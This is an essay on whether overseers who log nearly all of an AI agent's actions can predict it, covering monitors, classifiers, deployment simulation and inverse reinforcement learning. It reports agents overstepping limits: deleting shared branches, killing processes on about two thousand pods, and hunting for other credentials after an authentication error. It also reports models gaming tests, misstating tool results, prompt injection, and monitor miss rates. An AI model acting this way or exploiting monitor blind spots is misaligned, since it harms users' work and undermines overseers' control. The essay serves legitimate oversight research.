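# Oversight under full observability: can an overseer who sees nearly all of an AI's actions anticipate it?

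## What an overseer can see and what it means to anticipate an AI

AI oversight means watching what an AI system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. The overseer may be a person, a team or another AI system. Many AI systems now work as agents. A person sets a task, and the system carries out a long series of steps on a computer, running programs, editing files and contacting other machines with little further instruction. Tallinn and Ngo observe in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates* that once a general AI acts on its own over long periods, as it would have to do to run a company, the people involved may know very little about its specific actions.

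A natural way to oversee an AI is to record everything it does. Full observability is the limiting case, in which the overseer sees all or nearly all of the AI's actions. Anticipating the AI means saying in advance what it will do. Whether an overseer with full observability can do this depends a good deal on what counts as seeing and anticipating.

One example is Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic that takes requests in plain English and runs commands on a programmer's machine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a body of code, and copies may sit both on the programmer's machine and on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a search pattern to pick some out, and issued a command to delete them.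 The user may have meant only the local copies. Suppose the programmer's employer keeps a log, called the action record, of every command such an agent runs and every message and file that passes in or out.

### Levels of visibility

An overseer who sees only outputs gets the agent's final result, perhaps a message that the old branches are gone. The action record also shows the branch listing, the pattern used to select branches, the delete command and the server's reply. From these the overseer can tell that the agent deleted shared copies. Full observability covers what the agent did, but does not by itself include the reasoning behind it.

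Some overseers can also read the chain of thought, the text that a model writes while working, before it answers or acts. Deeper still are the activations, the numbers that a neural network computes as it runs, which researchers try to interpret. Finally there are the weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how the model responds to any input. Weights add something different in kind, because whoever holds them can run the model again. An overseer could replay the branch-cleaning session with the request reworded to mention local branches only, and check whether the delete command changes. (Rerunning an agent takes more than weights, since somebody also has to restore the files and servers it acted on.)

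Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this sort on a model with public weights in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. Two runs without any interference produced identical text on every case. When the researchers altered one component of the activations, the model's verdict on a piece of code changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they altered random components. The difference is only suggestive, but an overseer with only a log could not have tested for it.

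The same paper distinguishes four tiers of access to a model's reasoning: the internal computation, the raw text of the reasoning, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation that a user finally reads. Information can be lost or distorted at each step away from the computation. A summary, for example, may omit the hedging and backtracking a monitor needs to judge how confident the model was. Two overseers who both claim to see the reasoning may therefore have quite different information.

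Anthropic's experience suggests that more visibility does not always help an overseer. A classifier, an AI model that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, checks many of Claude Code's commands before they run. Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the agent's commands, but deliberately removes the results that tools return and the agent's own prose, which might lead the classifier to a bad decision. When Anthropic left both in, the classifier did worse on a set of real commands that had gone beyond what users wanted. Volume is another problem. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) points out that an overseer of several agents would have to obtain and process every tool call, retrieved document and reasoning trace from each of them.

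### Grains of anticipation

A forecast about an AI can be fine or coarse, and a claim that an overseer can or cannot anticipate it means little until somebody states the grain. Four come up repeatedly:

- The exact next action: the agent's next command will delete these particular branches.
- A class of actions ruled out: whatever the agent does tonight, it will not send code outside the company.
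- A rate over many runs: about so many sessions in a thousand will include a destructive command that nobody asked for.
- The final outcome: by morning the old branches will be gone and the program will still pass its tests, by whatever route.

Being able to anticipate an AI at one level of detail does not guarantee being able to at another. An overseer can see the exact delete command awaiting approval and not know whether deleting the branch will destroy a colleague's unfinished work. Conversely, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the self-driving company Nuro leaves research agents running overnight and expects finished code changes for review in the morning. Nobody at Nuro has to predict the individual commands to expect that result.

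Overseers usually rule out a class of actions by building a barrier, which takes little understanding of the agent. For example, Anthropic's classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outside destinations. Predicting that the agent will not do this then depends largely on how well the classifier recognises such attempts. When Anthropic first described the system, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

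Rates are the easiest thing to get from a large record. In the same tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary commands and missed 17% of 52 real commands that overstepped the user's wishes. A team can plan around figures like these, but the 17% is based on only nine missed commands, so the true miss rate could easily be half as high or much higher. Using any such rate as a forecast also assumes that future sessions will resemble the measured ones.

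### Predicting, detecting, explaining and preventing

Besides predicting what an AI will do, an overseer might want to detect, explain or prevent misconduct. Detecting misconduct means recognising it as misconduct, during the act or later. Explaining it means saying why it happened, and preventing it means stopping it before it takes effect. The coding agent shows that an overseer can succeed at some of these tasks and fail at others.

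Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might issue a dangerous command like the delete command above. It may have understood the request but taken too much initiative. It may have made an honest mistake, such as assuming that shared branches belonged to the user. It may have followed instructions that someone planted in a file or web page, an attack known as prompt injection. Or it may be pursuing a goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice. The classifier blocks the command in all four cases, so the overseer prevents the harm without learning which explanation was right.

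An overseer can also prevent an action without having predicted it. During one long session inside Anthropic, the agent attempted to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of processors. According to Anthropic, the classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone had foreseen them.

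An overseer can also predict an AI's actions without preventing them. Someone who knows that about one overstepping command in six will get past the classifier has a decent forecast of the rate, but that knowledge doesn't stop the commands. Similarly, someone who reads the log the next morning can detect a deletion perfectly, but too late to stop it.

Being able to explain an AI's action can be mistaken for being able to predict it. In another of Anthropic's cases, the agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. An overseer with the log can easily explain that something blocked the task and the agent looked for another way to finish it. But that explanation would have fitted just as well if the agent had stopped and asked for permission, so the overseer could not have used it to predict which of the two the agent would do.

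In a study by Li and colleagues, a monitor correctly sorted all 22 test cases by whether a misleading hint had changed a model's answer, but seven attempts to explain the effect by locating a compact cause inside the model failed. Detection was not hard in these cases, since a rule that looked only at the final answer did as well as the monitor. A monitor can also recognize a dangerous command but misjudge whether the user consented to it, as a classifier did in most of the misses that Anthropic examined.

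### When the overseer steps in

The oldest arrangement is approval before each action, often called having a human in the loop. The agent proposes a command and waits, so the overseer can block any of them, but users of Claude Code approve 97% of such prompts. Anthropic reports a study in which a research vendor swapped one prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 13.6% refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than a programmer at work, which may explain some of their carelessness. It is less obvious why that would make them block fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Users give more thought to broader decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent presents.

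In live monitoring, or human-on-the-loop oversight, an agent acts while a person watches and can stop it. Experienced users of Claude Code drift towards this approach, according to *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, Digital Watch's summary of Anthropic's usage research. They approve actions automatically more often, but also interrupt more often when something looks unusual. Live monitoring depends on the watcher understanding events quickly enough to act. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) doubt that anyone can do this for code written by a language model, because even a system's own developers often don't understand the effects of a change to it. I think they are right about predicting final outcomes but overstate the difficulty of recognising types of action, since a watcher can recognise a mass deletion without tracing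 its consequences.

Reviewing actions afterwards doesn't slow the agent down, and it works well when someone can undo the damage. Banks, for example, reverse some fraudulent payments days later. Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier, partly because programmers can inspect those edits later through version control, which stores earlier states of the code. Reviewing afterwards is less suitable for actions like deleting shared branches.

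In the fourth arrangement, AI monitors do most of the watching and report to people, mainly because there is too much for people to review themselves. OpenAI calls it impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a superior programmer. Claude Code's classifier decides most cases alone, and returns control to the user after three blocked commands in a row or twenty in a session. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that this is better than asking people to approve everything. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in the study would still have gone through, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

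Some of these arrangements stop harm, while others only find it. Manheim and Homewood use this difference to distinguish control from oversight. Control operates before or during deployment and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either takes place after the fact or belongs to policy and governance, and it works through detection, repair, or incentives to prevent the next failure. To prevent anything, oversight has to trigger some form of control. The distinction is not perfectly clean, since they also recognise an "active oversight" in which people monitor a system in real time and intervene. It also depends on where one draws the edge of the system. In their example, an automated production line with a human quality inspector can count as one controlled system or as a line plus separate oversight. Claude Code and its classifier can be described in the same two ways. In either case, they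 hold, supervision is useless without the ability to detect failures.

### Hidden action and hidden information

Economists faced a version of this problem long before AI. In a principal-agent relationship, one party, the agent, chooses actions that affect another, the principal. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, divided the difficulties into hidden action and hidden information. With hidden action, the principal cannot see what the agent does. A patient, for example, cannot check how diligent a physician has been, and cannot infer it from the result because luck also affects who recovers. With hidden information, the agent knows something the principal does not, so the principal may see the action and still not know whether it was the right one. Much of the literature calls these problems moral hazard and adverse selection, insurance terms that Arrow thought fitted only special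 cases.

One of Arrow's examples shows how a fully visible action can leave information hidden. A utility company serves customers with high and low demand, and it knows the proportion of each but not which customers are which. Suppose, using invented numbers and ignoring production costs, that low-demand customers value either a small or a large package at 10, while high-demand customers value the small one at 14 and the large one at 20. The company would like to charge 10 for the small package and 20 for the large. But at those prices a high-demand customer gains 4 by buying the small package and nothing by buying the large one, so everyone buys the small one. The company has a complete record of purchases but can't use it to tell the two kinds of customer apart.

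To separate them, the company must cut the price of the large package to 16 or a shade below, so that high-demand customers do at least as well by choosing it. In Arrow's notation the condition is

$$V_H(x_H) - M_H = V_H(x_L) - M_L$$

where $V_H$ is what a package is worth to a high-demand customer after production costs, $x_H$ and $x_L$ are the packages meant for the two types, and $M_H$ and $M_L$ are the company's markups on them. Watching more closely would not have helped the company. Changing the terms did.

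Full observability removes hidden action, at least if the record is complete and somebody reads it. The coding agent cannot delete a branch unseen. But hidden information remains, such as how the agent interpreted the request, whether it had grounds to think the branches were abandoned, and what else it could have done. Arrow mentions production units in a planned economy that conceal how much they could produce so as to get easier targets. Similarly, a log shows the program an agent wrote but not the better one it might have written. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026), a mathematical treatment of incentives for AI agents, formally separates the two problems. In one of its benchmark cases, the principal can assign the agent's action directly but may not know which action to assign, because hidden information remains.

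*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) likewise compares adverse selection to the opaque insides of AI models, but it defines moral hazard more broadly than Arrow did, to include cases where the agent has information that the principal lacks. Under that definition, a full log of actions would not be enough to remove moral hazard.

### Four views and the questions that divide them

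People disagree about how much it matters what the overseer still doesn't know. One view is that the regularities in a full record of a system's behaviour are enough to forecast what it will do. A second is that actions do not reveal goals and beliefs, so two systems with identical records may later behave quite differently. A third is that a system more capable than its overseer will surprise even an overseer who sees everything, because foreseeing its choices would take abilities the overseer lacks. A fourth is that monitoring works without prediction, because the chance of being caught and penalised changes the system's incentives.

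These views differ on four factual questions: whether anyone can infer a system's motives from a complete record of its actions, whether access to its chain of thought or activations improves predictions beyond what the actions alone allow, whether its behaviour under observation carries over to new situations or to moments when nobody is watching, and whether an overseer can take in everything that full observability makes available.

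## The view that a full record of behaviour is enough

People routinely predict each other without seeing inside anyone's head. A manager who knows that an employee hates confrontation expects the employee to email instead of visiting, and is usually right. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method the intentional stance. The predictor treats a person, an animal or a machine as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expects it to do whatever would serve those wants. If conduct is enough to predict a colleague or a dog, an overseer with a log of everything an AI has done should be able to predict the AI at least as well.

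Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, which means predicting from the laws of physics, and the design stance, which means assuming that a thing will work as its maker intended, as people do with an alarm clock. Hardly anyone could predict a chess program's moves by tracing its circuits or code, but anyone who assumes that it knows the rules and wants to win can expect it to take an undefended queen.

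In *True Believers* (1981) Dennett went further and argued that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way across a wide range of situations. On that account, an overseer who can predict an AI from its behaviour isn't missing a deeper fact about what it wants. Dennett conceded that an observer using the intentional stance can't predict a stock trader's exact deals for the day, but may well be able to predict that she won't buy utilities. Ruling out a class of actions like this is often enough for an overseer.

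The stance is less helpful when a rational agent might do either of two things, as when the coding agent hit an authentication error. But a log of how the same agent handled its last thousand such errors would give a good estimate of the odds of each.

### Advantages over an employer

The overseer of an AI can have a complete record of its actions, while an employer knows an employee only through a patchy record of meetings, finished work and other people's impressions.

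The overseer can also pool evidence across copies, because ten thousand sessions that run on the same weights are all evidence about a single system. By contrast, an employer who watched ten thousand employees handle one customer complaint each would learn about the workforce but little about any one employee.

An AI's overseer can also rerun the branch-cleaning session a thousand times and count how many runs end in deletion. If 30 do, the rate for that request is about 3%. This wouldn't work with an employee, who would remember the first time. With an AI, the main limit on the number of such tests is computing power.

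Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope drew on advantages like these in their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023). A developer can read and rewrite every weight in a neural network and calculate which changes would make a desired behaviour more likely, whereas people can influence one another only through rewards, punishments, persuasion and example. Belrose and Pope therefore call AIs white boxes, and put the risk that AI causes human extinction at about 1%. Their claim concerns full access, including access to the weights and control over training, which is more than a record of behaviour provides.

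The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in detail in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). Pope and Belrose's essay argues, among other things, that training would dismantle a secret plot inside an AI, because the circuitry that sustains the plot could do something more useful. Byrnes points out that a person can harbour a secret desire for years without acting on it, and that millions of other thoughts in the meantime needn't erase it. So the argument cannot hold for every system that learns. One can answer that it only needs to hold for training in which an outside party adjusts every connection towards a chosen result, as developers do with a neural network but nobody does with a human brain.

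That answer may be right, but it depends on how training works, not on what the overseer has seen the AI do. Even a complete log of actions won't reveal a desire that the agent never acts on. Having the weights isn't enough by itself either, because researchers can have every number in a network and still not understand what the numbers do. The case for relying on the record is stronger when the overseer only wants to know how often the AI will misbehave, a question for which there are standard statistical tools.

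### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an overseer tests an AI in $n$ independent runs and sees no failures. If the AI fails with probability $p$ in each run, the chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 clean runs the bound is 0.03%, which means that an AI with a higher failure rate would produce such a record less than 5% of the time.

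If the AI takes 10 million actions, a failure rate of 0.03% allows up to 3,000 failures. The real number might be zero, but the overseer can't tell from 10,000 clean runs. Thousands of failures may be tolerable if each is an untidy file, but much less so if one of them could destroy a company's data. To bring the bound down to one expected failure in 10 million actions, the overseer would need about 30 million clean runs.

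The bound also holds only if the runs are independent, and reruns can make a sample look larger than it is. Running 100 requests 100 times each gives 10,000 runs but only 100 different requests. If the AI fails only on a kind of request that makes up one in 500 of the total, there is an 82% chance that the test includes no such request, and rerunning the same requests doesn't change that.

The bound also depends on how many of the failures in the record the overseer recognises. If the overseer recognises only a fraction $r$ of them, the bound rises to roughly $3/(rn)$. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of a small set of real overstepping commands. At that miss rate, the bound after 10,000 apparently clean runs would rise only slightly, from 0.03% to about 0.036%. If a monitor missed nine failures in ten, it would rise to 0.3%.

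The most important assumption is that later cases will resemble the tested ones, and no number of runs can establish it. In a set of very hard security tasks, OpenAI's testers planted an illegitimate shortcut. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made a substantial attempt to use it in 55.4% of runs, while OpenAI's 2026 model, GPT-6 Astra, never did. OpenAI cautioned that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every limit in real settings, because the test covered two planted targets in unusually difficult challenges. The 3/n bound calculated from these runs would apply only to those challenges.

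### Forecasting failures that have not yet happened

A sample with no instances of a behaviour can still contain information about how likely that behaviour is. A request that a model refuses on the first try might succeed once in 5,000 tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a request's elicitation probability as the probability that a response to it shows a given behaviour. An overseer can estimate this by sampling many responses to the same request, or compute it directly for a specific piece of text from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

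Most of the danger usually comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one request in $n$ reaches, which is roughly the worst case to expect among $n$ requests. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to follow a regular pattern:

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-\beta}$$

They fit the constants $C$ and $\beta$ to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test and then read off the value for a much larger $n$. To take invented numbers, suppose the worst request in 100 succeeds once in 22,000 tries and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 1,800. The logarithm has shrunk by a quarter. If it shrinks by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase, the worst request in 10,000 will succeed about once in 280 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 70. The overseer gets a warning before seeing a single failure. (Extreme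 value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima, gives some reason to expect this shape but doesn't guarantee it.)

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst case among as many as 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. That rose to 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the worst few, underestimated it in 72%.

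A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some forecasts missed by much more. The average miss was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. Since 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average absolute error was below 0.02, so many of these errors were between one tiny probability and another. They would matter little in practice unless the number of requests were enormous.

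Jones and colleagues also studied actions closer to an agent's. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for a model, such as telling it to act as a health assistant, and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which would gain it power, keep it running or copy it elsewhere. Their forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average. A forecast is most useful when no instructions in the small test made the bad choice the likelier one. In those cases the error was 0.14, only somewhat better than the simpler method's 0.18. They acknowledge that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does when it can act freely.

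All of this extrapolates from a sample to a larger one of the same kind. Jones and colleagues assume that the test requests and the later ones come from the same distribution, and they never extrapolate by more than a factor of a thousand. They hope past requests will represent future ones for many kinds of risk, but note that attackers adapt to a model and users find new uses for it.

### Replaying real conversations

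One way to make the tested cases resemble later ones is to take them from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers there take a random sample of users' conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for known kinds of misconduct and searches them for new kinds. The share of replies it flags is the forecast. After release, the researchers check the forecast by grading real conversations with the new model in the same way.

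They applied the method to about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misconduct, and the figures below give the rates of some of these for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of misconduct | Previous model | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
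| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Stating things the model indicated were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows an impressive result. An overseer relying on the previous model's record would not have expected the rate to triple, but the replay came within 5% of the new value. The last row shows a bad failure. It covers calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast that this would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, so their forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

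The typical forecast was much closer than that, with a median error of a factor of 1.5 across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate was 10, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Among categories of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half, the replay predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older test, which uses prompts that had already led models to misbehave, was correct in 7 of 13.

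It is harder to beat the assumption that the new model will behave like the last one. For GPT-5.4, the replay was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories and did no better on the overall score that the researchers had chosen in advance. But it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially. A developer can't know in advance which categories those will be, but the advantage still matters because changes are what a developer most needs to know about.

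OpenAI's summary correctly describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered but leaves out part of the history. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The March forecasts did not significantly beat either the previous model's rates or the older test. The April forecasts clearly beat the older test, but the margin shrank when the researchers corrected errors they had found after seeing the results, and they say the corrected result should not count as confirmation.

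Most of the large errors seem to have come from the simulation rather than from changes in what users asked. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the rates should have matched reality, but in the worst categories they didn't. The researchers estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. This supports the view that a full record is enough, because engineers can fix a simulation more easily than they can foresee how people will use a new model.

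Forecasts also got only moderately worse when the conversations were less representative. When Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The forecasts were still usable, even though the chats were years old and came from users of much weaker models. Another advantage of replayed conversations is that they look like ordinary use, so a model is unlikely to treat them as a test.

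### Forecasts for coding agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because an agent changes files and contacts other machines. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage that the developer wants to forecast. OpenAI instead uses another model to simulate the tools' responses. This second model is given the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time and a store of past tool responses. In Williams and colleagues' test, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

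OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applied this to its own employees' coding sessions. It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the highest rate in the simulation at 0.00251, or about one coding task in 400. OpenAI says it saw increases of similar size when employees actually used the model.

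This is a success for the method, but the test was less independent than it looks. Some of the replayed sessions came from employees' use of an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the new model had helped create some of the situations the simulation started from. OpenAI also gives no observed rates to compare with the forecast. For ordinary ChatGPT use, it predicted a 40% rise in forbidden sexual content and a fall of about 30% in false claims to have finished a task. It could not fairly check the equivalent forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. The GPT-5.4 test remains the best one published until developers keep a method fixed long enough to score it over several releases.

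For the next model, GPT-6 Astra, the forecast was instead a decrease. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Failures too rare to sample

Even a very large replay cannot measure very rare behaviour. OpenAI says its method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Finding an unfamiliar kind of misconduct takes even more evidence. When Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, they assumed their audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under those assumptions, the bound is about $20/n$ instead of $3/n$, or 2.9 cases per 100,000. They found no new kinds, but one could still occur almost 300 times in 10 million replies.

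There is also little evidence that the audit would catch new kinds of misconduct. The researchers knew of only one significant new kind in ChatGPT across these releases, calculator hacking. Their audit would have found it before GPT-5.1 came out, but they established this afterwards, and the behaviour was fairly common.

Developers can search for rare failures instead of waiting for them to turn up. Schwettmann, in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, describes how the research organisation Transluce trains AI agents to find situations in which a model will show a given behaviour. One agent found that a model encouraged a simulated depressed user to self-harm. But Schwettmann notes that such a search doesn't show how likely the situation is in real use. A replay can measure how common a failure is, but it misses the rarest ones.

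Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two. A developer would oversample the conversations most likely to go wrong, then correct the resulting failure rate for how unusual those conversations are. The developer could then estimate the rate of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations without replaying tens of millions of them. This would not help with a failure that depends on a capability only the new model has, if nothing in the old conversations gives the model an opportunity to use it.

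## The view that actions do not reveal goals and beliefs

Two coding agents could have identical action records from ten thousand sessions, in which each always asked the user before deleting a shared branch. One asks to protect other people's work. The other asks because a classifier blocks unapproved deletions, and blocked commands slow it down. While the classifier is running, an overseer can predict both agents' actions equally well from their records. If the company switches the classifier off, the protective agent will keep asking and the other will stop.

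People who hold this view accept that a record of an agent's actions supports forecasts about similar cases. But they argue that behaviour in a new kind of case depends on the agent's goals and beliefs, and that many combinations of these fit any record, however complete. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that the data do not single out one explanation. In several settings, researchers have worked out exactly how much a complete record leaves undetermined.

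### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a developer specifies a reward, a number that measures how good each result is, and the system learns behaviour that collects as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches the behaviour and tries to infer the reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards are consistent with a given pattern of behaviour. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), their motives included modelling how people and animals learn and giving a machine a reward that it could use to behave well in some domain.

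A reward is often a much shorter description of an agent than a list of what it does in every situation, and it may still apply when the situation changes. By contrast, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) notes that a model does not transfer to new environments if it copies behaviour on one fixed task and leaves out the intent. An overseer worried about new situations would therefore want to know the AI's reward.

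The standard setting is a Markov decision process. The world is in one of a number of states, the agent picks an action, and the action determines the probabilities of the next state. Rewards that arrive later count for less, by a factor $\gamma$ (say 0.9) for every step of delay. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every state, so an overseer who knows the whole policy knows more than any log could contain. Ng and Russell proved that a policy $\pi$ is optimal for a reward $R$ exactly when, for every action $a$,

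$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

Here $P_\pi$ is the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy, $P_a$ is the same table when the agent takes action $a$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The expression $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ gives the total discounted reward the agent will collect starting from each state. The inequality means that the agent could not do better by leaving its policy for one step and then returning to it.

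If $R$ is zero everywhere, the left-hand side is zero whatever the policy, so the inequality holds. Any behaviour is optimal for an agent that finds every result equally good. Many other rewards satisfy the inequality too. Ng and Russell treated this as a key difficulty and suggested picking a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the largest possible margin. That gives the observer an answer, but the agent's actual goals need not be the ones that maximise this margin.

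Few overseers will worry about an agent that wants nothing. The problem also disappears in a common variant of the model, in which agents choose better actions more often but not always. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that a constant reward no longer explains every behaviour in this variant. An agent with a constant reward would choose at random, so purposeful behaviour rules out a constant reward.

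A more awkward ambiguity survives. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem that, in this variant, behaviour in one environment determines the reward only up to what it calls a state-dependent potential. The observer can attach any number $\Phi(s)$ to each state $s$ and change the reward for taking action $a$ there to

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')\mid s,a] - \Phi(s)$$

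where $s'$ is the next state. In effect the agent gives up the number attached to the state it leaves and receives the discounted number attached to the state it enters. Along any path these payments cancel, apart from the one for the starting state, which the agent cannot change. So $r$ and $r'$ produce the same behaviour.

Two rewards that lead to the same behavior in one environment can lead to different behavior when the environment changes. Suppose a coding agent earns 10 for finishing a task and nothing for anything else. An altered reward also adds 5 when the agent writes a set of tests and subtracts 5 when it runs them. Ignoring discounting, these changes cancel out, so the agent has nothing to gain by behaving differently, and a record of its actions would not show which reward it has. Then a fault starts deleting test files as soon as the agent writes them. An agent with the original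 reward has no reason to keep writing tests. An agent with the altered reward gains 5 each time it writes them and never loses it, because it never gets to run them, so it could go on writing them indefinitely.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives an even simpler case. An agent in a maze always takes a shortest route to a square called x. It may want to reach x and be indifferent to every other square, or it may also like a square called y, though less than x, and pass through y when one of the shortest routes goes that way. Both explanations fit the same complete policy.

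Amin and Singh distinguish this sort of ambiguity from a harmless kind. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to all of them, does not change what an agent would do in any environment, so an overseer can ignore the difference. The uncertainty about y matters because it affects where the agent will go if somebody rebuilds the maze.

### Rational and anti-rational agents

All of this assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants, or at least that its mistakes are random. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They consider a machine that tries to learn what a human wants, and humans make systematic mistakes. The observer then has to infer both the reward $R$ and the planner $p$, which stands for everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including skill, bias and error.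 A pair $(p, R)$ fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

Their first theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$. So without assumptions about the planner, behaviour does not restrict the reward at all.

One can object that this planner is a cheat, because it has the answer written into it. Armstrong and Mindermann's more interesting example starts from a sensible pair and reverses both halves. For any planner $p$, define an opposite planner $-p$ that treats every reward as if it were its negative:

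$$-p(R) = p(-R), \quad\text{so that}\quad -p(-R) = p(R)$$

An agent that turns down every opportunity to send code outside the company may want to keep the code inside and be competent at doing so. But it would behave identically if it wanted to send the code out and reliably chose whatever served that aim worst.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simplicity gives almost no reason to reject the second description, even though most people would dismiss it as absurd, most obviously because it is more complicated. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an object, which is the most general formal version of Occam's razor they know of. Adding two minus signs to a program that describes the competent agent turns it into a program for the anti-rational one, so the difference in length is a small constant.

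Preferring simpler explanations can even lead an observer to choose an empty explanation over the true one. The observer can say that the agent gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever it does, and that it greedily takes the largest immediate reward. This adds only a few lines to a description of the policy. A realistic account of a person would add far more, because it would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for a product, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

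The claims about reversed and empty explanations follow from a short proof that assumes a reasonable programming language. The assumption is needed because somebody could design a language in which the true explanation takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex, and they give arguments for this.

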